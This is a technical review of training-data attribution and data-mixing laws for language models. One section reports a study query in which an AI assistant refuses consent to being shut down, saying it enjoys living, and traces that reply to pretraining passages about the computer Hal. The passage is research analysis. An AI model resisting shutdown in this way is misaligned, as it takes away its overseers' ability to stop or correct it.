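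The effect of removing a small amount of data tends to be hard to distinguish from the random variation between retraining runs. Removing more data at once would make the effect easier to measure, but it also makes the formula less accurate. In the same study, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as the team removed a larger share of the training set.

### Tracing a refusal to be shut down

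Despite these problems, influence functions are one of the few ways to connect a large language model's output to particular training texts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work.

The main obstacle was the Hessian. An older algorithm, LiSSA, handles it in small steps, typically hundreds to thousands of them, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025). Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total.

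In one of their queries, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks if it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. The team then searched pretraining text for the passages that most influenced this reply.

For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was science fiction in which a lonely spaceship computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The second was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert and facing a snake. Another highly influential text described chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body. These passages shared few words with the query, but all concerned a wish to carry on when faced with an ending. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages, including one about bishops in colonial America, shared words or short phrases with the query,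 such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning.

The team did not retrain a model without the passages about Hal, so there is only weak evidence that these passages cause the larger model to refuse to be shut down. They compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and left open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They also expected the method to miss some nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

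Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they included only some of the network's layers. The assistant that gave the reply had been fine-tuned, but the influence estimates are for pretrained models, so they exclude any contribution from fine-tuning data.

Even if the estimates are accurate, removing the Hal passage would probably change little, because the team found that influence on a typical output was spread over many sequences rather than concentrated in a few. The list of passages is better read as a hypothesis about the kind of text that matters. Testing it would require pretraining models with and without that kind of text, as Tice and colleagues did for documents about well-behaved AI.

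The estimated influence of a passage fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. A summary of the passage's content would be the same for either order, so a predictor based on summaries could not distinguish the two versions.

### How MAGIC follows a whole training run

The classical formula uses only the final model. In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom instead differentiate through every training update. With the seed and data order fixed, they calculate the exact derivative of the final model's output with respect to the weight of each training example.

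To illustrate the calculation with the five numbers from before, suppose training starts with an estimate of 0 and takes two steps. In each step, every number pulls the estimate toward itself by a tenth of the distance between them. The distances in the first step add up to 20, so the estimate moves to 2. In the second step they are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 8, which add up to 10, so the estimate moves to 3.

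We can find the influence of the 10 by working backward from the last step. In the second step, the 10 raised the estimate by 0.8, all of which remains in the result. In the first step, it raised the estimate by 1, but only half of that remains, because the second step closes half the gap to the mean from any starting point. The derivative is therefore 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the predicted result without the 10 is 3 − 1.3 = 1.7. Running the two steps on 1, 2, 3 and 4 takes the estimate from 0 to 1 and then to 1.6. The derivative is exact, but the straight-line prediction is off by 0.1 because removing the 10 is a large change.

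MAGIC does the same for networks with millions or billions of weights, using an earlier algorithm called REPLAY:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights.
2. Go back one update and calculate how much each example in that batch contributed to the output through that update.
3. Carry the gradient back through the update, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each example's contributions.

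Going backward requires the state of the model at every step, and storing them all would take too much memory. REPLAY stores a small number of states and recomputes the rest. In practice, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, it takes 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. But each additional output needs its own backward pass, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of outputs, while for TRAK and EK-FAC it stays roughly constant.

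Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random parts of the training set, retraining with the same seed and data order, and comparing the predicted loss on each test item with the true loss. The score is the average rank correlation over test items, as in the tests of TRAK. With 1% of the data dropped, the average was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions and answers, the average was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true losses in value.

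### What the correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 cover

The gap between MAGIC and the older methods is partly due to the choice of test. TRAK and EK-FAC are usually meant to estimate the average outcome over seeds, but here the true outcome came from a single run with a fixed seed. Seed noise therefore lowers their scores, perhaps by a lot, because removing a random 1% of the data has only a small effect.

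A random 1% deletion also leaves the composition of a training set almost unchanged at any level coarser than individual examples. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 50,000 examples, of which 3,000 are refusals. Dropping 500 examples at random removes about 30 refusals, give or take 5, and refusals remain 6% of the data. Every training set in such a test would have practically the same domain proportions and the same description of its content. MAGIC predicts how the resulting models differ because it uses the exact list of examples.

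A developer is more likely to wonder what would happen without any of the 3,000 refusals. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions became less accurate as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because the true output curves away from the straight-line prediction. The published tests cover only random deletions, and dropping all the refusals could be harder to predict than a random 20% deletion, even though it removes only 6% of the data. In a random deletion, the effects of different examples partly cancel out. Refusals probably all push the model in the same direction, so removing them together could take it much further from the original run.

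The training procedure also has to be smooth, which many standard ones are not. For the language models, MAGIC uses a standard optimizer with a small added constant that keeps the derivatives from becoming too large. Another workaround is to start the calculation after a few hundred steps of normal training, but this leaves out the influence of any data the model saw in those steps.

The outputs in these tests were all losses, which change gradually as the weights change. A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a model refuses a request, can flip abruptly and has no useful derivative. MAGIC accepts any output with a suitable derivative, so it could be applied to the log-probability of a particular refusal instead. These tests don't show whether it would predict that log-probability as well as it predicts loss on a test question. The log-probability of one refusal also differs from a model's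 overall refusal rate, which depends on many possible replies to many requests.

The tests show that a simple sum can predict the outcome after a small change to a known run. They remove randomness by design, so they can't support Betker's claim that the seed makes no difference. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would predict average behavior. Each seed would need its own training run and its own backward pass for every output.

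### Predicting the spread over training runs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and try to predict how removing data would change that distribution.

The average may not fully capture a document's influence. Suppose five models trained on the full dataset refuse 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62% of a set of requests, while five trained without a certain document refuse 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The mean is 60% in both cases, so a method that predicts averages would assign the document no influence. But without the document, a developer could no longer predict closely how often any single model would refuse.

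To estimate the effect of removing a training example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full dataset and calculate how each model's weights would change if the example were missing. They can do this by differentiating through the training run or by using a classical influence function. They treat the adjusted models as a sample of what retraining would produce and compare their outputs with those of the original models.

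In a small regression problem, the method identified a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, the team used the method to choose training images whose removal would make results vary less between runs, and retraining without those images confirmed that it did.

This view also offers another explanation for the poor results in earlier tests. The team writes that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of models, so a comparison between single runs mostly measures chance. With enough repeated runs, common attribution methods approximated the shift well. Bae and colleagues blamed the low correlations mainly on what the formula computes, and both explanations could be partly right. Repeating runs reduces the noise but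 doesn't remove the effect of damping or of stopping training early.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that the two ways of calculating the shift converge if training continues long enough with steadily shrinking updates and settles at a minimum. The derivative through the whole run then approaches the classical influence function, apart from movements along directions in which the loss is flat. The result allows the loss to have many minima. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training.

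MAGIC's large advantage over EK-FAC is consistent with that theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement in practical training runs, because they often stop well before they settle and EK-FAC only approximates the Hessian.

For a developer about to train a model with a new seed, a predicted distribution is more useful than a prediction for one past run because it would give both the expected behavior and the likely range around it. However, the evidence for this approach comes from much smaller models, trained on simple regression problems and digit classification, and the outputs were numerical predictions and losses, not dispositions.

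## Mixture laws that predict loss from domain proportions

Datamodels and influence functions start from the list of examples in the training set, but developers planning a pretraining run usually work with domain proportions. A mixture law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from those proportions. Developers use it mainly to choose a mixture without pretraining a large model on every candidate.

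### Fitting a law to small models

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two domains. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million weights on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text. Once they had subtracted a constant from the loss on a domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For any number of domains, this suggests the formula

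$$L_i(r)=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(-\sum_j a_{ij}r_j\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on domain $i$ and $r_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the training data. The constant $c_i$ is the loss that no change of mixture removes, and $k_i$ sets the scale of the rest. The weight $a_{ij}$ measures how much training on domain $j$ helps with domain $i$. If it is negative, that training hurts.

In a hypothetical example, a corpus contains only code and web text. The law for loss on code has a constant of 1.0, a scale of 2.0, and weights of 1.5 for code and 0.2 for web text. With 10% code, the weighted sum is 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.33, so the predicted loss is 1.0 + 2.0 × e^(−0.33) = 2.44. The predicted loss falls to 2.11 with 30% code and 1.85 with 50%. The first 20 added percentage points of code therefore lower the predicted loss by 0.33, and the next 20 lower it by only 0.25.

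To test the law, Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text. They fitted the law to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web text. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses gave errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105, so the law's error was more than 90% lower in each domain.

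Interpolation helps explain this success. Domain shares must lie between 0 and 1, so an unseen mixture usually has fitted mixtures on all sides of it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many formulas predict well for this reason, and one of their other candidates did about as well with more coefficients. The result is good evidence that loss can be predicted from domain shares, but it gives little reason to prefer this particular formula.

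Predicting the loss of a large model takes three steps:

1. Train small models briefly on each mixture, and fit a power law that predicts their loss after longer training.
2. Fit a second power law across model sizes to predict the loss of a large model on each of those mixtures.
3. Fit the mixture law to these predicted losses, and use it to find the best mixture among those that nobody has tried.

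Ye and colleagues used this procedure to choose a mixture for a model with a billion weights. After training on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments), the model performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture. That shows the chosen mixture was better than the default, but beating the default is a less demanding test than predicting the loss itself.

### BiMix and RegMix

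The exponential law needs a weight for every pair of domains. For the 22 domains of the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, it has 528 coefficients. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, reduced this to five per domain, or 110, with a formula that also covers the number of training steps $s$:

$$L_i(r_i,s)=\frac{A_i}{r_i^{\alpha_i}}\Big(\frac{B_i}{s^{\beta_i}}+C_i\Big)$$

This formula is simpler because it predicts the loss on each domain from that domain's share alone. If the exponent $\alpha_i$ is 0.1, halving the share of code raises the loss on code by 7%, whether books or mathematics replace it. This may often be close enough, because Ye and colleagues found that most domains in the Pile had little effect on one another. Ge and colleagues report errors below 0.2% when they extrapolated the loss, and an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.97 on unseen mixtures.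 But the formula fails when a domain is absent, because the predicted loss goes to infinity as the share goes to zero. Models trained without code still have a finite loss on code, which is why Ye and colleagues rejected power laws in the domain share.

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train many small models on diverse mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from the domain proportions, and train a large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. This works as long as the best mixture for small models is also among the best for large ones, even if the small models don't predict the large model's loss. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), describes the bias from such stand-in models as unavoidable and lists limited transfer between models and domains among the field's main problems.

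### How a well-fitting law can give poor advice

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) evaluated both the fit of these formulas and the mixtures they lead to. They trained models with 160 million weights on six combinations of two, three or seven domains. The exponential law, which they call log-linear, had an average R² of 0.991. A second kind of law, which predicts the change in loss over the next stretch of training as a linear function of the current mixture, averaged 0.947.

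The second law had the smaller mean squared error, 0.0001 compared with 0.0009. Its R² is probably lower because losses vary less over one stretch of training than over a whole run. Both laws were also fitted to a wide range of mixtures, from 10% to 90% of a domain in the two-domain cases, which raises their R².

They then used the exponential law to choose mixtures and compared the results with balanced sampling, which gives every domain the same share and needs no trial runs. The table gives the average perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

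| Domains | Balanced sampling | Law fitted on ten full runs | Law fitted on shortened runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | 35.9 | 36.7 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| All seven SlimPajama domains | 26.4 | 28.1 | 37.7 |

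With ten full trial runs, the law beat balanced sampling in four of six settings. With shortened runs it did so in only two, and with seven domains it did far worse. None of the three other published methods that Chen and colleagues tested beat balanced sampling in all six settings either.

One reason is that a formula can have the right form but the wrong coefficients. In the seven-domain setting, the good fit came from a sweep of 40 mixtures. When the law was used to choose a mixture, there were ten runs from which to estimate nine coefficients for each domain. Chen and colleagues suspect that this small budget explains the poor results with many domains. Searching for the lowest predicted loss adds to the error, because it favors mixtures whose loss is underestimated.

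The differences in average loss between mixtures are also small compared with the prediction errors. Suppose the loss on web text in the invented corpus follows a law like the one for code, with a constant of 2.0, a scale of 2.0, and weights of 1.5 for web text and 0.2 for code. The average of the two losses is lowest at 50% code, where it is 2.355, and rises to 2.362 at 40% and 2.384 at 30%. A mean squared error of 0.0009 corresponds to a typical error of 0.03, which is enough to make 30% look as good as 50%. Balanced sampling is hard to beat when the average loss changes this little near an even split.

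Chen and colleagues' method, Aioli, estimates the weights during training and adjusts the mixture to match. It beat balanced sampling in all six settings, by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity. But because it learns the weights from the run in progress, it doesn't predict the outcome in advance.

### Transfer to larger models and new mixtures

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put mixture and scale into one formula. For a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, with shares $h_i$, their simpler version predicts

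$$L=E+\frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}}+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In one version of the law, the mixture has its own term, separate from scale, so the predicted best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second version, the best mixture can change with scale.

They fitted the law to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights, then tested it on larger models trained on unseen mixtures: four mixtures at 3 billion weights and one at 7 billion. The average error of the simpler version ranged from 0.31% on C4, a collection of web text, to 4.45% on Wikipedia. For a loss of 2, those errors would be about 0.006 and 0.09. The version that lets the best mixture depend on scale cut the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the GitHub error from 1.17% to 2.51%.

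Shukor and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures chosen by the law. The mixture chosen to minimize average loss over the seven domains achieved the lowest average loss, beating an even split and the standard proportions. They needed about 10 mixtures to fit a law for four domains and about 20 for six or eight. The law assumes that the mixture stays fixed throughout training and that no text repeats.

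Several newer laws reportedly do better. Shukor and colleagues found that theirs extrapolated to unseen mixtures better than the exponential law and BiMix. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares its law with all three and with RegMix, and reports that its mixtures gave the lowest perplexity in each of four settings. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the law and reports gains for models with up to 55 billion weights, of which about 1.2 billion are active at a time. Since each new law does better in the paper that proposes it, the choice of formula probably matters less than how the comparison is set up.

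The most informative recent test, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), concerns languages instead of domains. It covers 64 model configurations trained on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The paper's law predicts the loss on each language from the model's size, the number of experts, the number of languages and the amount of text in that language, and gives repeated text less weight than new text.

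They then trained models on two new 12-language mixtures, one of similar and one of diverse languages, and predicted the losses on the seven languages that both mixtures contained. Without refitting their law, they got a typical error of 0.026, compared with 0.102 for the best earlier law.

That result is impressive, but the difference between the two mixtures was harder to predict. A developer needs that difference to choose between them, and the 0.026 error in predicting the losses themselves is little guide to how well the law predicts it. Assuming no difference gave a typical error of 0.0167, so the true differences were about that size. A law without information about which other languages were present did slightly worse, at 0.0171. Adding terms for text in related languages and in the same script reduced the error to 0.0130, which is about 39% less squared error than assuming no difference.

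The law was also less accurate when extrapolated to a larger model. Dag and colleagues trained a model with 21 billion weights, 1.15 billion of them active, for 68.7 billion tokens. The law's R² fell from 0.997 on the largest models in the original grid to 0.865. Its typical error rose from 0.029 to 0.173, and would have been 0.316 without the correction for repeated text. Short trial runs can even be misleading about which mixture is better. With equal amounts of text per language, training on 200 languages made the largest models in the grid better on the 12 original languages early in training but worse later.

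An average loss can also hide worse results on individual languages. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded training from 50 to 200 languages and added enough computation to restore the average loss on the original 50. The loss on 32 of those 50 languages was still higher than before.

### Facts that appear abruptly

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) reports a more serious failure of smooth prediction. The researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies into web text and trained models from scratch, then tested whether a model could exactly complete sentences such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is". Since the facts are random, a model can only get them right consistently by memorizing them.

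In one experiment, models with 70 million weights trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the mixture rose from 10% to 25%, then began to climb once the share passed 30%. For models with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. When the share was fixed and model size varied, accuracy similarly stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly to more than 60%.

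More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-weight model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. For shares of 30% and above, the team fitted a power law to the training time models needed to reach 40% accuracy. At a share of 25%, training took more than 2.9 times as long as the power law predicted.

The jump also appears in the loss on the biographies, so it isn't an artifact of scoring only exact answers as correct. Loss on one small, uniform domain can change as abruptly as accuracy.

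Gu and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model can store only a limited amount of information, called its capacity, and that training allocates this capacity where it lowers the overall loss most. In an invented example, the first unit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by 8, the second by 5, the third by 3 and the fourth by 2. Each unit used for biographies lowers the loss by 2.5, and four units can store all the biographies. The best allocation for each total capacity is as follows.

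| Capacity | Units for web text | Units for biographies | Total fall in loss | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 26 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 100% |

The model with a capacity of 3 has nearly enough room for all the biographies but stores none, because using that capacity for web text lowers the overall loss more. Raising the biographies' share of the mixture increases how much each unit of capacity used for them lowers the loss, so models start storing them at a smaller size.

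Gu and colleagues turn this into a prediction. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the mixture and $p$ the frequency of one fact within the biographies. A unit of capacity spent on facts lowers the overall loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C+AM^{-\alpha}$, a further unit spent on web text lowers the overall loss by $(1-r)\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The model starts to learn facts when the two are equal:

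$$r\,p=(1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

For a small share $r$, the frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing is therefore proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a power law in model size.

To check this, they trained models of different sizes on biographies that appeared at 100 different frequencies, and recorded the frequency at which each model's accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152, compared with the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text alone. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare, rather than the predicted 19 times. They found a similar pattern in three families of open models, although they had to use Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appeared in training.

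So the jumps are partly predictable, but not from domain shares alone. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the training data fixed but used only 56.25% of the biographies, so the model saw each one more often. A 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost none of the biographies when trained on all of them then got about 40% of the full set right. With 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was near zero again. A mixture law would predict the same loss for all three corpora because their domain proportions are identical.

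The usual tests of mixture laws would also miss such thresholds. Shukor and colleagues fit their laws on mixtures in which each domain had a share of at least about 10%. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open language model. They warn that at shares that low, a small trial model may reveal almost nothing about what a larger model will learn from the domain.

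### Why the average stays smooth

In the capacity example, the total fall in loss does not jump when the model begins to store biographies. The third unit of capacity lowers the loss by 3 and the fourth by 2.5. The two uses of capacity are almost equally valuable at that point, so the average loss is nearly the same whichever one the model learns. But over the next four units, the model goes from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them.

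Real corpora smooth the average further because they contain many facts and skills that differ in frequency and difficulty. If a thousand facts each have a different threshold, a growing model learns them one after another, so the total rises gradually even though the model learns each fact suddenly. The biographies show a jump because they are all equally common and hard. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less apparent in mixed sources such as Wikipedia, but they still expect each fact to have a threshold.

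Competition between domains for a model's limited capacity may also explain why mixture laws work. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* derives the smooth dependence of loss on domain shares partly from this competition. In this account, a domain's loss changes gradually as its share grows, as long as the domain contains many things to learn and they don't all become worth learning at the same share.

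## How much the pretraining corpus explains of benchmark scores

Mixture laws predict loss, but developers usually compare finished models by their accuracy on benchmarks. Researchers have measured how much that accuracy depends on the corpus either by comparing existing models or by training new ones that differ only in their data. Composition seems to matter little in comparisons of existing models and a great deal when only the data varies, mainly because existing models differ in so many other ways.

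### A regression over 92 open models

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the size, number of training tokens and main architectural choices of 92 openly released language models with 11 million to 110 billion weights. They also recorded the percentages of web text, code, books, reference works and academic papers in each model's pretraining data. For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted a predictor built from many small decision trees to two thirds of the models and tested it on the rest, rotating until every model had been tested. Starting with size and token count, they repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the error most, and stopped when no feature helped.

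The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the benchmarks. The "median guess" is the error from predicting the median score for every model.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens | All features | Reduction from extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science exams) | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 | 16% |
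| GSM8K (math word problems) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |

Most of the improvement over guessing comes from model size and token count. On ARC Challenge, these two features cut the prediction error by 8.87 points, and all the other features together cut it by another 0.69.

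Liu and colleagues don't report separate gains for data and architecture, but their lists of selected features give some indication of how much each contributes. For XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the only added feature was the percentage of web text, and it reduced the error by 16%. For GSM8K and a logic test called LogiQA2, where the gain was 3%, all the added features describe either the training data or text the model generated. For the other nine benchmarks, the added features cover both data and architecture. For MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, four of the six added features were architectural.

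The paper probably overstates the gains somewhat. The team chose features by how much they reduced the error on these same 92 models, so some may have reduced it only by chance. Its very small p-values don't rule this out, because they come from 50 random reshuffles of the same models.

### Code share and web text

The documented percentage of code was among the selected features for seven of the 12 benchmarks. Models trained on a higher percentage of code tended to score higher on HumanEval and lower on language tasks such as Lambada and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% code as a reasonable compromise. They also found that models whose output looked more like web pages tended to do worse on TruthfulQA.

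They checked both findings by training models with 460 million weights on controlled mixtures, using 10 billion tokens for each model. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% cut the loss on HumanEval solutions from 1.533 to 1.350. The loss was 1.331 at 25% and no lower at 30%. Over the whole range, the loss on Lambada, which tests language, rose only from 3.406 to 3.426.

The evidence on web text is much weaker. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9% with 30% web text to 28.0% with 90%, a difference of about seven of the benchmark's 817 questions. The mixture with 50% web text did best on the team's loss-based measure.

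### Why existing models make a poor experiment

The controlled runs were necessary because a regression on existing models can't separate the effect of data from the effects of developers' other choices. A team that filters its text carefully is also likely to choose a newer architecture and tune its training well, and the database contains little information about tuning. For example, models with RMSNorm, a simple way of rescaling values inside the network, score about 2.3 points higher than others after adjustments for size, token count and publication bias. If the developers who adopted RMSNorm also had better text, some of those points are due to the text. Similarly, an apparent effect of the percentage of one type of data can reflect the skill of the teams that chose it.

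Model families add to the problem because the cross-validation doesn't appear to keep each family in a single fold. Seventeen of the 92 models are Pythia models, all trained on the same corpus or its deduplicated version, so a predictor could learn to recognize Pythia by the percentage of code in its training data. That would help it predict the score of another Pythia model, but not the effect of a new corpus.

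Many developers don't disclose what their corpora contain. To estimate the contents, Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the texts by domain. They tested this method against three known corpora. The share of web text in the generated data correlated with the real share at 0.92, but the correlation was 0.68 for code and only 0.37 for books.

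The predictor for ARC Challenge scores uses the frequency of question words in a model's output, which can be measured only after the model is trained. The predictor's accuracy is therefore only partly evidence that training-set composition predicts benchmark scores.

### DataDecide and its 25 recipes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) removed the confounding by training all the models themselves. They prepared 25 data recipes from popular English corpora. Some recipes leave out code or Reddit posts, some apply stricter quality filters, and some blend two corpora in different proportions. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about a billion weights, on each recipe with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Models of the same size have the same architecture and training settings, so apart from chance, the differences between them when fully trained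 come from the recipe.

The team then tested whether the recipe that does better in a small model also does better in one with a billion weights. They compared 300 pairs of recipes, and the winner of each pair was the recipe with the higher average score over three large runs. On the average of ten benchmarks, the recipe that scored higher at 150 million weights was the winner in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller models used about 2% of the compute of the large runs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

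This is useful to developers, but the prediction comes from small models trained on each recipe, not from a description of the data.

The success rate varies greatly between benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the models and gave the percentage of pairs in which the 150-million-weight models picked the right recipe. For the second column of results, they ranked models of both sizes by the probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of by accuracy.

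| Benchmark | Ranked by accuracy | Ranked by probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (easier science exams) | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 76.7 |

Choices based on accuracy were little better than chance for SocialIQA and the two math benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues found BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even harder to predict. They could predict its winners better than chance only from partly trained versions of the large models themselves.

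Benchmark scores are predictable when recipes differ by more than would be expected from chance. Among models with a billion weights, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes. Heineman and colleagues divided the range of scores across the 25 recipes by the noise, measured as the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a run. This ratio, calculated for small models, explained 63% of the variation in success rates. For the large models, it was 21 on ARC Easy and 1.2 on GSM8K. Twenty-five scores that differed only by chance would normally span about four standard deviations, so the recipes made no detectable difference to GSM8K accuracy. Even the large models were too small to solve many GSM8K problems, whatever their training data.

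Probabilities are more sensitive than accuracy because they can rise before a model gets any more answers right. But a good forecast of probabilities doesn't guarantee a good forecast of accuracy. When Magnusson and colleagues used the small models' probabilities to predict the large models' accuracy, their success rate rose to about 80% on programming but stayed close to chance on math. It exceeded 80% on math only when they ranked the large models by probability too, instead of by accuracy. The high math figures are therefore more like the loss predictions of mixture laws than a forecast of how many problems a model will solve.

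### Swapping the architecture instead

DataDecide keeps the architecture fixed, so it can't show whether data matters more than architecture. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained Llama (a transformer, like most language models) and Mamba (a very different design) on three corpora, and added models released by others. For each model, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same corpus fell on nearly the same curve whatever their architecture, but changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially.

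This is better evidence for Betker's view than his own impressions, but it compares models that have reached the same loss on general text. An architecture that learns faster can still get further along the curve with the same amount of training. The result also concerns loss, not accuracy. The curve fitted Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge well even though Mamba never did better than chance there.

### What one kind of text changes

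Training recipes differ in many ways at once, so comparing them reveals little about which texts matter. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus by register, or kind of text, such as news, song lyrics or how-to instructions. They trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of 12 registers and five combinations, using 100 billion tokens per model, and tested the models on nine benchmarks.

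The model trained on how-to instructions was among the best on PIQA and HellaSwag and among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Adding opinion pieces to a mixture of instructions and descriptions greatly improved CommonsenseQA scores and also raised MMLU scores. Adding narrative texts as well sharply lowered MMLU scores. SocialIQA scores changed little whatever the training text, and no model trained on a single kind of text gained more than about 3 points on it between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens.

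These effects are hard to assign to a single register. Every model saw the same number of tokens, so adding opinion pieces left less room for other texts, and a drop on one benchmark may come from having fewer of those texts. The team also trained only one model per mixture. Adding opinion pieces raised the nine-benchmark average from 46.6% to 47.5%. If each benchmark varied independently by 2 points between seeds, the high end in DataDecide, the difference between two averages would typically vary by about 0.9 points by chance.

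The combinations also scored higher than their parts did alone. The mixture with opinion pieces consists of four equal parts. Models trained on each part alone scored 46.5%, 44.7%, 45.2% and 44.7%, while the model trained on the mixture scored 47.5%. Predicting the mixture's score from the average of the four, 45.3%, would have given a result about 2 points too low. The diminishing returns in mixture laws may explain this, since a quarter of each kind of text can bring much more than a quarter of its benefit.

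### The share that belongs to composition

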